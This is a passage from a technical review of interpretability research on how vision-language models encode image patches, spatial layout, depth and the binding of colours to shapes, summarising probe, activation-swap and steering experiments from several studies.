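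In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7 per cent of the object's tokens matched its name at the best layer for each image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5 per cent over 253 photographs. These percentages are hard to interpret. Picking the best layer for each image raises them, but counting tokens like "diam" on a sweater as misses lowers them, even though "diam" describes the patch better than "sweater" does. The best layer also differs between objects in the same model, according to *Encoded but Unused* (2026), so a readout at one fixed depth will miss some of them.

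A failed readout is weak evidence that local content is absent. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes late layers in which the readout gave commas, articles and prepositions for image patches. After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches gave words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Even a successful readout can't show whether a token works like a label or varies by degrees with what it represents, because the method returns a word for any vector.

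Some developers think the loss of local content is serious enough to counter through training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training objective that ties each image token to words that describe its patch, because mixing image and text tokens can degrade visual information.

### Tokens that lose their patch

Some tokens barely describe their own patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such tokens in DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. Their output vectors, about 2 per cent of the total, were roughly ten times as long as the rest. They came mostly from uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours, and first stood out around layer 15 of 40.

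Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what these long vectors encode. The probes correctly predicted the grid position of 42 per cent of ordinary tokens, but only 23 per cent of the long ones. The long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch, but much better for classifying the whole image. A probe on one long token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for an ordinary token.

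Darcet and colleagues propose that the network recycles tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture. When they trained models with a few extra tokens that belonged to no patch, which they called registers, the long vectors disappeared from the image. In our picture, 544 of the 576 patches are white, so many tokens could be recycled this way.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in a version of CLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By changing where such neurons were active, they could place long vectors wherever they chose. They used this to counter a known weakness of CLIP, which may misclassify an object that has the name of a different object written on it. The writing caused errors on 50.5 per cent of test images. When the researchers moved the long vectors onto the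 writing, it caused errors on 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image.

So a token that the network takes over loses the content of its patch. The result also supports the idea that the remaining tokens stand for their own patches, because if the content of the writing had already spread across the image in a usable form, overwriting it in one place would have helped less.

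Removing these vectors seems to do vision-language models little harm. Jiang and colleagues moved them out of a LLaVA model's image features into an extra token that the language model never received, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. In Neo and colleagues' experiment, replacing the long vectors, about three per image, spoiled at most 5 per cent of LLaVA 1.5's answers. If these vectors were the only exceptions, one could still treat the image features as largely map-like.

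Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the problem is wider. They found the patch token most similar to the vector that summarises the whole image, then checked whether that patch lay inside the box around the main object. It did in 42.7 per cent of images for a standard vision transformer and 68.4 per cent for a ResNet, an older kind of network that builds up its features from small neighbourhoods. Adding registers removed the long vectors but did not raise the score.

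The patches most similar to the summary were often background, and deleting the top half of them from the picture hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. Shi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the object had spread into background tokens during processing. They attribute this to global attention combined with training that rewards only a correct judgement about the whole image. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model raised the share of images in which the most similar patch was on the object from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. If they are right, encoders that mostly use windowed attention, such as Qwen2.5-VL's, should have more local tokens.

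This is compatible with Neo and colleagues' results if mainly the gist of the picture spreads across tokens. Their objects were small and seldom the main subject, so a summary was less likely to include them. A background token might then carry "street scene" or "dog photo" while the details of a small object stay in the tokens near it.

### Shuffling the tokens after the encoder

If the arrangement of the image tokens represents the arrangement of the scene, scrambling the tokens should ruin answers about where things are. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by putting LLaVA 1.5's image tokens in random order before they entered the language model.

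| Benchmark | Accuracy in normal order (%) | Accuracy in random order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.2 | 77.35 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA (questions that often involve relations) | 61.36 | 58.62 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and spatial relations) | 56.59 | 56.26 |

Qi and colleagues describe the model as treating the image as a "bag of tokens". That may be right, but the benchmarks are a weak test of it. When the researchers retrained the model with all 576 tokens averaged into one, accuracy fell by at most 8.5 per cent. A single token has no arrangement, so most of the benchmark questions can't depend heavily on how the tokens are arranged.

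They also built a test from coloured shapes, similar to those in our picture, whose answers depend only on the shapes' positions. LLaVA 1.5 was right 80 per cent of the time about which colour was in a given part of the image, but only 37 per cent of the time when a question about colours depended on their relative positions. A shuffle would be more informative on questions like these than on POPE.

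The shuffle may also have left some position information in place. It came after the encoder and the projector, so every token kept its contents, including anything the encoder had added about its place. Shuffling the labels on a seating plan destroys the plan, but a list of entries like At(a, 96, 192) can be shuffled without harm because each entry includes its own coordinates. The small losses are consistent with the language model either ignoring the layout or using position information inside the tokens. They count against the idea that LLaVA 1.5 relies on the order of the tokens as a map.

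Order matters more in some other models. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) found that a language model for three-dimensional scenes performed better with the standard patch order than with random orders. In a version whose tokens came from points in space, grouping the tokens by object worked better than ordering them by patch. A language model may therefore benefit from a consistent order that doesn't mirror the scene.

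### The pooled vector

CLIP's pooled vector is the extreme case, since it has no spatial parts. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument that such a vector cannot represent which property belongs to which object.

CLIP scales its pooled vectors to length one and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. Let s and c be the vectors for a picture of a square and a picture of a circle. The vector for a picture with both shapes should be as close as possible to s and c and as far as possible from the vectors for other objects. Vectors for many unrelated objects roughly cancel when added, so the best vector points in the direction of s + c.

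Colour must change the vector only a little, because a red square should still be closer to a blue square than to a circle. Kang and colleagues model this as a small step towards the word for the colour:

red square = (1 − δ)s + pr

Here δ is a small number, and p depends only on δ and on the angle between the shape and the colour word. If red goes equally well with squares and circles, p is the same for both. Let q be the matching number for blue. A picture of a red square and a blue circle then has the direction

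(1 − δ)(s + c) + pr + qb

A blue square and a red circle give exactly the same sum as a red square and a blue circle, since addition does not record which colour came with which shape. A similar argument applies to position. If one picture shares its objects' place in the frame with a second picture and their left-right relation with a third, its vector should be closer than average to both of the others. But in the best solution, any increase in one similarity lowers the other by the same amount.

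The strong form of the conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Kang and colleagues' conditions for an ideal space are inequalities. The vector for a picture of two shapes must be closer to their names than to other names, and the vectors for the two colour pairings must differ. Adding a small extra component for the pairing to s + c would satisfy both conditions. An ideal space is impossible only if the vector must be the best possible one for naming the objects, which leaves no room for anything else. The argument does show that CLIP's way of comparing vectors favours names over pairings and positions, so any signal for pairings or positions is likely to be weak.

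Experiments on real CLIP models fit this weaker conclusion. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reported that pictures generated from CLIP's pooled vectors often mixed up objects and their attributes. Kang and colleagues found that one CLIP model scored 30.5 per cent on a test of spatial relations, where chance was 25 per cent. They then left its encoders unchanged and trained a small network on the grid of similarities between every patch token and every word of the caption, which scored over 62 per cent. A small network trained on the pooled vectors instead stayed at chance.

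The patch tokens thus gave the researchers spatial information that they could not get from the pooled vector. But the grid of similarities did not look like a labelled map, because words for an object tended to have low similarity with the patches that contained it. Shi and colleagues similarly found that background patches are often the closest to the summary of the image. The small network had to learn to interpret this reversed pattern.

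### Which encoders and which layers

How well a token describes its patch depends on the encoder's training. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the position probes on several models. Given an ordinary token from the largest DINOv2 model, the probe identified its exact position in a 37 × 37 grid 45 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.67 patches. For a small CLIP model with a 14 × 14 grid, it was right 7 per cent of the time, with an average error of 3.87 patches. Always guessing the centre of that grid would give an average error of 5.35 patches. The researchers attribute the difference to DINOv2's training, which requires the network to predict the content of hidden patches. CLIP's training only requires the network to match whole pictures with their captions.

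A token can stand for its patch without encoding where the patch is, just as a pixel's color in a photograph does not encode its coordinates. Reconstructing the pixels is therefore a fairer test of the parts principle. In both of these encoders, the reconstruction error was much larger for the long vectors than for ordinary ones, nearly three times as large in DINOv2. In Swin, however, an encoder that uses windowed attention, the long vectors did slightly better than the rest.

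Local detail also seems to fade over the encoder's layers, at least in CLIP. When Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA 1.5 with features from the middle of the encoder as well as the last layer, accuracy on the coloured shapes rose from 59.3 to 64.8 per cent. In the language model, the match between tokens and words for their patches improves again towards the middle and late layers, but this may be because the tokens encode their content differently, not because that content becomes more local.

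For LLaVA 1.5, then, the part of the weak principle about single tokens holds roughly, at the scale of regions. Most tokens represent their patch and its surroundings, mixed with some information about the whole picture, but a few no longer represent their patch at all. Tokens in newer models with other encoders may represent their patches better or worse.

The principle also requires relations between tokens to stand for relations in the scene, and where an object's content is located is only weak evidence of that. Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens of the squares in one picture with those from a picture that showed the squares in a different order. The model's answer about the order stayed the same, but it changed when they replaced whole strips of the image, including the background.

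## Where is the layout of a scene encoded, and does the model use it?

A vision-language model could encode the order of three squares in the squares' own tokens, in the surrounding tokens, or in its language model, which also receives each token's position in the sequence. Cui and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these possibilities.

Each of their pictures showed three coloured squares, coloured shapes, or small images of things such as a key or a bell, evenly spaced in a row or a column. The model had to complete a sentence like "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Besides Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers tested Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and Mistral's Pixtral-12B. Pixtral was right only 55 to 63 per cent of the time, while the others scored at least 96 per cent.

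### A code for "the one on the right"

A language model computes its next word from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Cui and colleagues copied this vector from one run into another, one layer at a time, to find out what it contains at each depth. Suppose the picture in the first run has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the question is about the left. The picture in the second run has a black square on the right, and the question is about the right.

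In Qwen2-VL-7B, the model still answered red when the vector was copied at any layer up to 19. From layer 23 on, it answered black, as in the second run. Between those layers it answered blue, which is wrong in both runs. There the vector apparently encodes "the one on the right" without a colour, and the model then finds the colour in the first picture. All five models showed the same pattern in their later layers.

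So the models use an ordering code, a signal that marks an object's place whatever the object is. This experiment doesn't show where the signal comes from.

### Strips of position

To look for the source, Cui and colleagues trained their probes for left, middle and right on the image tokens as they leave the projector. They used the tokens of the items in 90 pictures, and the probes were almost always correct on 30 new pictures. They then applied the probes to the background tokens, which they had not used in training. The probes labelled the empty tokens above and below the left square "left", and likewise for the other two positions, so the labels formed vertical strips across the picture.

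Cui and colleagues suggest that background tokens encode the order of nearby objects, but the strips alone don't show this. If every token contains a signal for its own column, a probe trained to separate squares on the left from squares on the right will learn that signal and classify background tokens by column too.

Gemma 3 provides good evidence for this simpler explanation. Its strips are already present at the encoder's input, where a probe gave the correct label an average probability of 0.90 on background tokens in the strip and 0.20 on tokens elsewhere. At that point no patch has received information from any other, so an empty patch cannot encode anything about the squares. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder uses only rotary encoding, the strips form over the first five to ten layers. When the squares lay on a diagonal, the strips were diagonal too. The same token can therefore belong to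 a vertical, horizontal or diagonal strip, depending on what the probe has learned to separate. This is expected if tokens encode both a row and a column.

Another experiment shows that the tokens of the squares encode more than these coordinates. Cui and colleagues made two sets of pictures, one with the row of squares further to the left and one with it further to the right. The last square of the left-hand row was in exactly the same place as the first square of the right-hand row. A probe trained on both sets has to label a square at this place "right" in one set and "left" in the other. If the tokens encoded only each square's position in the picture, the probe could do no better than chance at the shared place, and could get about five in six labels right overall.

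The probe was right 81 per cent of the time at the input of Gemma's encoder, close to that limit, and 99 per cent of the time by layer 10. The encoder's attention layers must therefore add information about where a square is relative to the other squares. The absolute position also remains, since a probe trained on only one of the two sets was right on the other at most 10 per cent of the time in Gemma, and between 17 and 60 per cent of the time in Qwen2-VL, where chance was 33 per cent.

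### Swapping the strips

The swap experiments test whether the language model uses any of this layout information. For example, suppose one picture has red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second has them in reverse order. The experiment replaces the tokens of the red square on the left of the first picture with those of the red square on the right of the second, and does the same for the blue squares. Each position in the first picture keeps its original colour, but the tokens on the left now come from the right of the second picture, and those on the right come from its left.

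If the tokens carry a usable signal of which side they are on, the model should now answer "blue" when asked what is to the left of the green square. Cui and colleagues reliably got this answer only when they swapped whole strips of tokens. In Qwen2-VL, these strips were four tokens wide, around squares two tokens wide. In the 7-billion-parameter model, these swaps worked at the encoder's output and at every layer of the language model up to about layer 23.

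The swap doesn't change the colour at any position in the language model's input sequence, but the model answered according to the position information inside the tokens, not their order in the sequence. This is stronger evidence than the shuffling experiment of Qi and colleagues, whose result could also be explained by LLaVA 1.5 ignoring the layout.

It is less clear why swapping the squares alone fails. The background in the same column may contribute to the signal, as Cui and colleagues conclude. But a strip also includes the tokens right next to the square, and Neo and colleagues found much of the information about an object in a ring one or two tokens wide around it. Swapping each square together with such a ring would help separate the two explanations.

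The result varies between models. In Gemma 3, swapping strips of the encoder's output had no effect when the squares were in a column. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap had no effect at the language model's input but worked from the first layer on. This fits the model's design, because a swap at the input doesn't change the vectors from the encoder's intermediate layers. In Pixtral, the swap worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which suggests that the encoder supplies little usable order information and the language model must compute the order itself.

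### The language model's own code

The other language models can also work out the order without the encoder's order information. Cui and colleagues removed that information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that stood alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. On the coloured squares, where chance was 33 per cent, this reduced accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98 to 57 per cent in Gemma 3. The drop shows how much the models depend on the encoder's signal. In one case, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on the small images of objects fell to 19 per cent.

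Under these conditions, swapping only the tokens of the squares did change the answers, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B's language model. These layers must have built a new code for the order, presumably from the tokens' positions in the sequence. Unlike the encoder's code, this backup code is attached to the objects and represents almost only their relative order. When the researchers shifted the row so that relative and absolute position predicted different answers, swapping the encoder's strips gave both answers substantial probability, while swapping the backup code did so only for the answer predicted by relative position.

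So the backup code is closer to a numbered list of objects, while the encoder's code also has a value for empty places, as a map does.

### Strengthening the code in photographs

Swaps need pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect, and photographs rarely come in such pairs. For photographs, Cui and colleagues therefore tried strengthening the order signal to see whether this corrected errors. They used COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with labelled spatial relations, and asked questions such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the newspaper. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the two options in both orders, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

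They trained probes on photographs that the model had judged correctly, and added the directions p that the probes had learned to every image token h:

h ← h + αp

The strength α ranged from 1 to 15. Random directions served as a control.

| Change to the image tokens | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy (%) | Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 60 |
| Random directions, best strength for each item | 57 | 65 |
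| Order directions, best strength for each item | 72 | 82 |
| Order directions, one strength for all errors | 65 | 77 |
| Order directions at strength 6, all items tested again | 54 | 71 |

The rise to 72 and 82 per cent is an upper limit, because the researchers picked a strength for each item that happened to correct the answer, which requires knowing the right answer. It also leaves out any harm, because they applied the change only to items that the model had got wrong. The last row includes the harm. In Gemma, the change corrected 23 per cent of the errors but made 18.5 per cent of the correct answers wrong. In Qwen2-VL-2B, those figures were 37 and 6 per cent.

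The researchers also chose one strength using about 70 per cent of the errors and tested it on the rest. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the order directions corrected 18 of 52 held-out errors and random directions corrected 9. In Gemma, which they tested on a smaller set of photographs, the order directions corrected 15 of 62 and random directions 7. On Gemma's left–right questions alone, the difference was only 9 against 7 out of 41. The difference was much larger on stitched photographs of household objects, at 15 against 0 out of 33 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 78 against 17 out of 134 in Gemma. So the order directions correct more errors than random ones, but the earlier figures overstate the difference for everyday photographs. The larger Qwen models made too few errors on COCO-spatial for a useful test. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, made only six.

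It is also unclear why the change helps. The formula, as Cui and colleagues write it, adds the same vector to every image token, so it does not increase the difference between tokens on the left and tokens on the right. Any benefit must come from how later nonlinear steps respond to the shift. The swaps are therefore better evidence than these corrections about the form of the code.

### A map or a list of coordinates?

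These results support two readings. On the first, the encoder's output is like a map with a grid printed on it. Every token has a position, even those for empty parts of the image, whereas a list of facts about the scene would normally include only the objects. Positions also change coherently across the image, and later layers use them.

On the second reading, the code is closer to a set of symbols. If the model needs background tokens to tell which square is on the left, then a token from an empty patch helps represent something that isn't in that patch, and parts of the representation no longer correspond simply to parts of the scene. Cui and colleagues call the code symbolic, which fits research on text showing that language models use such order labels to look up an object's properties.

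In Qwen2-VL-2B, the direction for one axis also worked on the other. A probe trained on left and right corrected 33 per cent of the errors about above and below, compared with 35 per cent for a probe trained on above and below and 2 per cent for random directions. A shared code for "first" and "second" would be more natural in a list than on a map, where left–right and up–down are different dimensions.

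The code counts as symbolic because it does not depend on what the object is, but neither does a grid reference on a map, which weakens the argument from symbols. The transfer between axes is harder to reconcile with a map. However, the left–right probe classified only 60 per cent of objects correctly as above or below, where guessing would give 50, so the two axes cannot share most of their code. The result is also uncertain because it is unclear why adding these directions helps at all.

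Three evenly spaced squares give too few positions to show whether the code varies gradually or consists of the labels "first", "second" and "third".

### Position tags on words

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sixteen in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They looked for layout in the words of the question, such as "dog" in "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?".

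They first ran each model on a photograph and its mirror image, and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. The answer matched the run that supplied the image-token activations in early layers and the text-token activations in later layers. Copying only the activations at the words for the objects affected the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, so spatial information seems to pass through these words on its way from the image to the answer.

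To isolate that information, Kang and colleagues placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid on top of natural backgrounds, producing 86,400 pictures. Let φ(o, i, j) be the vector at the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j), and let φ̄(o) be its average over all sixteen cells. The difference

Δ(i, j) = φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)

removes what the vector encodes about the object in general. Averaging the difference over many objects leaves a tag for the position, which the researchers call a spatial ID. They extracted these tags from 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they projected the sixteen tags onto a horizontal and a vertical direction, the tags formed an approximate 4 × 4 grid.

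They then tested whether the models use the tags by adding the tag for one side to an object's word and subtracting the tag for the opposite side. On COCO-spatial, this reversed the model's preference between the right and the wrong answer in about 64 per cent of cases (the median over the models), compared with 29.5 per cent for noise of the same size. The figure for noise is probably high because each added vector was five times as long as the word's own vector, far outside what the model normally processes. The difference between the two figures is therefore more informative than the 64 per cent alone.

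The tags also affected several relations as positions should. Moving an object's tag away from the other object made "far" more likely and "near" less likely. Moving it between two others made the model more likely to describe the object as in between. Tags would have these effects if they encoded coordinates or a map, but not if they encoded a separate fact for each relation.

Kang and colleagues offer a simple account of where the tags come from. Suppose that a patch vector is the sum of a part for content and a part Pψ(i, j), where ψ is the positional encoding and P a fixed matrix. If attention from the word "dog" goes mostly to the patch with the dog, the word's vector receives both parts. Subtracting the average over positions then leaves

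Δ(i, j) ≈ M(ψ(i, j) − ψ̄)

where M is a matrix that is the same for every object and ψ̄ is the average positional encoding. In three models, a linear map of this kind with only three independent components explained 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in the tags. So the position information that designers put into a model can reach the words in almost its original shape.

These tags resemble the entries At(a, 96, 192) and At(b, 288, 192) in the list of coordinates for the red square and the blue circle. The arrangement of the two words in the sentence is unrelated to the arrangement of the objects. But each tag varies with position in steps that form a grid, so it isn't an arbitrary label. In some of the models, the horizontal and vertical directions were strongly correlated, which may be related to the transfer between axes that Cui and colleagues observed in Qwen2-VL-2B. In LLaVA the two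 directions were separate, and horizontal tags did not affect answers about above and below.

The model may also use the tags to answer questions that are not about space. In 100 pictures, each with two objects of different colours, Kang and colleagues swapped the colours but left the objects in place. Copying the vectors of the colour words between the runs on the original and altered pictures changed the answers much more than copying those of other words. They suggest that a colour word receives the tag of the place where that colour appears, so that the model can match it with an object that has the same tag.

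### The flat picture or the scene?

So far, "layout" has meant the layout of the picture. A photograph of a room also depicts a three-dimensional scene, in which the object on the left may be several metres further away than the one on the right. A model could represent where things are in the frame, where they are in the room, or both.

The first hint that frame positions dominate also comes from Kang and colleagues. In LLaVA 1.5, the tags that shifted answers between "above" and "below" also shifted them between "front" and "behind". The model seems to judge depth by height in the picture, which often works because distant things on the ground appear higher in a photograph than near ones.

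El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, proposed two conditions for representing a three-dimensional scene, which later research has largely adopted. The features should encode the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, and they should represent the same point of a surface in the same way from different viewpoints. To test the first condition, they trained small nonlinear probes on frozen encoders. The probes recovered depth and orientation in fine detail from DINOv2, which learned from images alone, but little more than rough expectations from CLIP, such as that the floor is close. To test the second, they matched patches between two views by the similarity of their features. All the encoders did much worse when the views were far apart, and they concluded that the features were "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

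Newer encoders do well on depth even without special training. *MuM* (2025) describes an encoder that learned from several views of the same scene at once. With its features frozen, it estimated depth and surface orientation better than some older encoders but worse than DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

Encoders inside vision-language models also carry such information. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that the models judged the slant of a textured surface badly, although linear probes could recover it from the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probes worked best in layers 17 to 19 of 32, and the pattern was similar in three models with other encoders. The errors seem to arise when the language model processes the encoder's output.

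Encoders are weaker at representing a point consistently across viewpoints, particularly if they learned from captions. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) matches patches in one view of an object to the most similar patches in a second view, and reports how often a match lies close to the same physical point. The figure was 64.4 per cent for DINOv3 and 49.4 per cent for SigLIP 2, the family of encoders that Qwen3-VL uses. The DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters, far more than the SigLIP 2 model, but the smaller DINOv2 scored only 4.3 points lower.

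A high score on this test doesn't show that an encoder represents a scene in three dimensions. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) found that DINOv2 matched points across views very well, but probes recovered the overall three-dimensional structure poorly from its features. An encoder can match the ear of a toy cow in two photographs by recognising the ear, without representing where it is in space. DINOv2's matches are also imprecise, and *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports that they drift away from the correct point as the viewpoint changes.

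The encoders seem to represent the scene as it appears from the camera, with depth attached to places in the picture. They do not seem to represent a layout of the room that stays the same when the camera moves. A camera-based representation would still be a map in the weak sense, with depth as one more property that varies across it.

### Whether models use depth

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether answers depend on this depth information. They rendered rooms with two simple objects and asked which was closer to the camera. In some pictures, the two objects appeared equally large and the closer one was higher in the frame, although closer objects usually appear lower. Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 42.8 per cent of these correctly, compared with 94.4 per cent when height and size both pointed to the right answer.

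Yet the image tokens did contain the correct depth order. The researchers averaged the tokens of each object and took the difference, d = c₁ − c₂. A linear readout of d was right on 99.0 per cent of the same misleading pictures. They had trained it on scenes in which neither size nor height predicted depth, so it could not have learned to rely on those two cues. But the rooms contained fog that thickened with distance, so a probe could read distance from each object's colours. In photographs with misleading height, the readout was right 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent when a grey image replaced the photograph.

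To see whether later layers respond to this signal, Zou and Marttinen strengthened it. They added the depth direction to the tokens of the object the readout identified as closer and subtracted it from the other object's tokens. Unlike the change to the COCO-spatial photographs, this increases the difference between the two objects. On the misleading pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent, while random directions had almost no effect.

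The method worked less well elsewhere. On photographs with misleading height, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 75.0 to 80.6 per cent, but the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fell from 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. A model may therefore make little use of a depth signal even when the signal is readable.

The result may also depend on how precisely one tries to read depth. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zou and Marttinen could read which object was closer with over 97 per cent accuracy at every layer of the language model. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) found that a linear probe's error in reading depth values from Qwen3-VL grew twelvefold between the first layer and the last. A nonlinear probe was as accurate at the last layer as the linear one had been at the first. Perhaps the order of two objects stays linearly encoded through the layers while their exact distances do not.

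*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) shows why such probes need a comparison. Dan rendered objects on a flat floor and trained a linear probe to recover their floor positions from the image tokens inside Qwen3-VL-4B. The probe explained 93 per cent of the variation in depth. A linear regression on exact measurements from the 2D image, such as the objects' outlines and where they touch the floor, explained 87 per cent, and a nonlinear method using the same measurements explained 95 per cent. Since these measurements alone were enough to recover most of the floor plan, the probe's success shows that the language model receives this information, but not that it has a floor plan.

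Dan also asked models to draw the scene from above by listing coordinates. He scored the drawings on an index that is 0 for a copy of the flat picture and 1 for the true layout. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored −0.01, Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.07 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.60. People judging real scenes score around 0.5 on a similar measure. All three models could reason about floor plans, since they answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly when given the true coordinates and exact definitions of the relations. The drawings are only indirect evidence about the layout inside the models, because they are outputs and were poor predictors of the models' errors on individual questions.

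In the two Qwen3-VL models whose internals he could change, Dan swapped the depth signals of two objects, with the difference between them scaled to four times its natural size. This reversed 7 to 9 per cent of the answers about which object was closer, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for random changes. The effect is small, and it could come from height in the picture instead of depth, because the two are almost always correlated in these scenes.

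## Are objects and their properties tied together by discrete symbols?

A model can represent where things are without representing which colour belongs to which shape. A list of the colours and shapes in our picture of a red square and a blue circle would be the same if the square were blue and the circle red. Cognitive scientists call the task of keeping the right properties together the binding problem. People sometimes fail at it too, as the illusory conjunctions in Treisman and Schmidt's experiment show.

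A propositional format uses names to show which properties belong to the same object. In the list Red(a), Square(a), Blue(b), Circle(b), the name a connects red with square. A map connects them by putting both in the same place. A model that correctly reports the colour of the square must bind colours to shapes somehow, but its answer doesn't show how.

### What symbols would look like in a vector

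*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains how vectors could function as names. It studies language models that process only text, where adding up word vectors alone would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. The solution is to pair each element, or filler, with a role such as subject or object, multiply the filler's vector by the role's vector, and then add up the results.

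In our example, suppose red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), and treat the shapes as roles, with (1, 0) for square and (0, 1) for circle. The tensor product, written ⊗, is a table of all the products of a filler's numbers with a role's numbers. With a semicolon between the rows of each table, the two pictures become

red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle = [1 0; 0 1]

blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ circle = [0 1; 1 0]

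Multiplying the first table by the vector for square gives (1, 0), which is red. Multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is blue.

McCoy and colleagues found that sums of this kind closely approximate the internal vectors of seven language models. The approximation worked even for combinations they left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. After a model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they edited its vectors to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

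If vision-language models bind properties with symbols, similar edits should work on pictures. A researcher should be able to change an object's index, the vector that serves as a or b, without changing the object's colour or shape. The same index should work for a red square in one picture and a green triangle in another, across different questions, and with properties that the researcher did not use to find it.

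A digital map would also pass these tests, since one can move a label on a seating plan without rewriting it. Unlike places on a map, the names in a list are arbitrary, so exchanging a and b throughout the list leaves the described scene unchanged. A place on a map has neighbours and a distance from every other place, so exchanging two places changes what the map represents.

### Finding the object that the text leaves out

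In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for indices in seven open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families. They gave each model a picture of several objects and a text that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the remaining one. For our picture, the text would be "In this image there is a red square and a", and the correct continuation would be "blue circle".

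They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads. A head is one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. In Qwen2-VL, the process runs as follows:

- **Layers 12 to 16.** At the words "red square", the heads match the description with the image and retrieve an index for the object's place. Here that is the left.
- **Layers 18 and 19.** At the last token, other heads use the index of the object already described to select the index of the one still missing, which is on the right.
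- **Layers 20 to 27.** A further group of heads uses the selected index as a query. It matches the keys of the image tokens on the right, and the heads retrieve "blue" and "circle" from them.

To identify the first group, Assouel and colleagues ran the model with the same text on a second picture, in which the objects had swapped places. They copied the outputs of individual heads at the words "red square" into the run on the first picture. If a head retrieves an index, the model should treat the object on the right as already described, select the one on the left, and wrongly repeat "red square". For the second group, they copied outputs at the last token and expected the same mistake. For the third, they changed only the missing object's properties in the second picture and expected the model to name the new ones. They scored each head by how far copying its output shifted the model towards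 the expected answer.

These stages fit Cui and colleagues' finding that the last token encodes "the one on the right" a few layers before it encodes a colour. They also fit the attention pattern in an earlier version of the study, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), where the heads that retrieve properties attended mainly to the image tokens of the object the model was about to describe.

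### Editing the index

The next experiment tested whether the index is separate from the object. Assouel and colleagues rendered realistic scenes with two animals of different colours, such as a red dolphin and a green camel. They averaged the heads' outputs over many scenes to get one vector for "left" and one for "right", and used these to edit the output o of a head:

o ← o + α(d₁ − d₀)

where d₀ is the vector for the place that the model had selected, d₁ the vector for the other place, and α the strength of the change. The models then gave the colour of the wrong animal, as predicted, in more than 79 per cent of cases, for all seven models and all three groups of heads. This is good evidence that the index does not depend on what the object is. The exact figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination.

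The image tokens also carry the index. In the earlier version of the study, each picture had four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, and Qwen2-VL-7B had to name the colour of a given shape. Swapping the indices of two objects in layers 21 to 28, by changing only the keys of their image tokens, made the model report the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. The same swap was much less effective in earlier layers, as expected if only the later heads use these keys to find properties.

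This seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues, who could not reliably change the answer by swapping the squares' tokens without also swapping the background's, but the tasks were different. Cui and colleagues asked what was next to another square, so the model first had to work out which place the question referred to. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in late layers, when the model had already selected a place and only needed to look up the colour there. An object's own tokens may be enough for looking up its colour, while comparing places also involves the background.

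Indices also transfer between tasks. Assouel and colleagues took index vectors from the description task and added them while the models answered questions such as which colour was directly above a given object. Accuracy improved in all five models that had room to improve.

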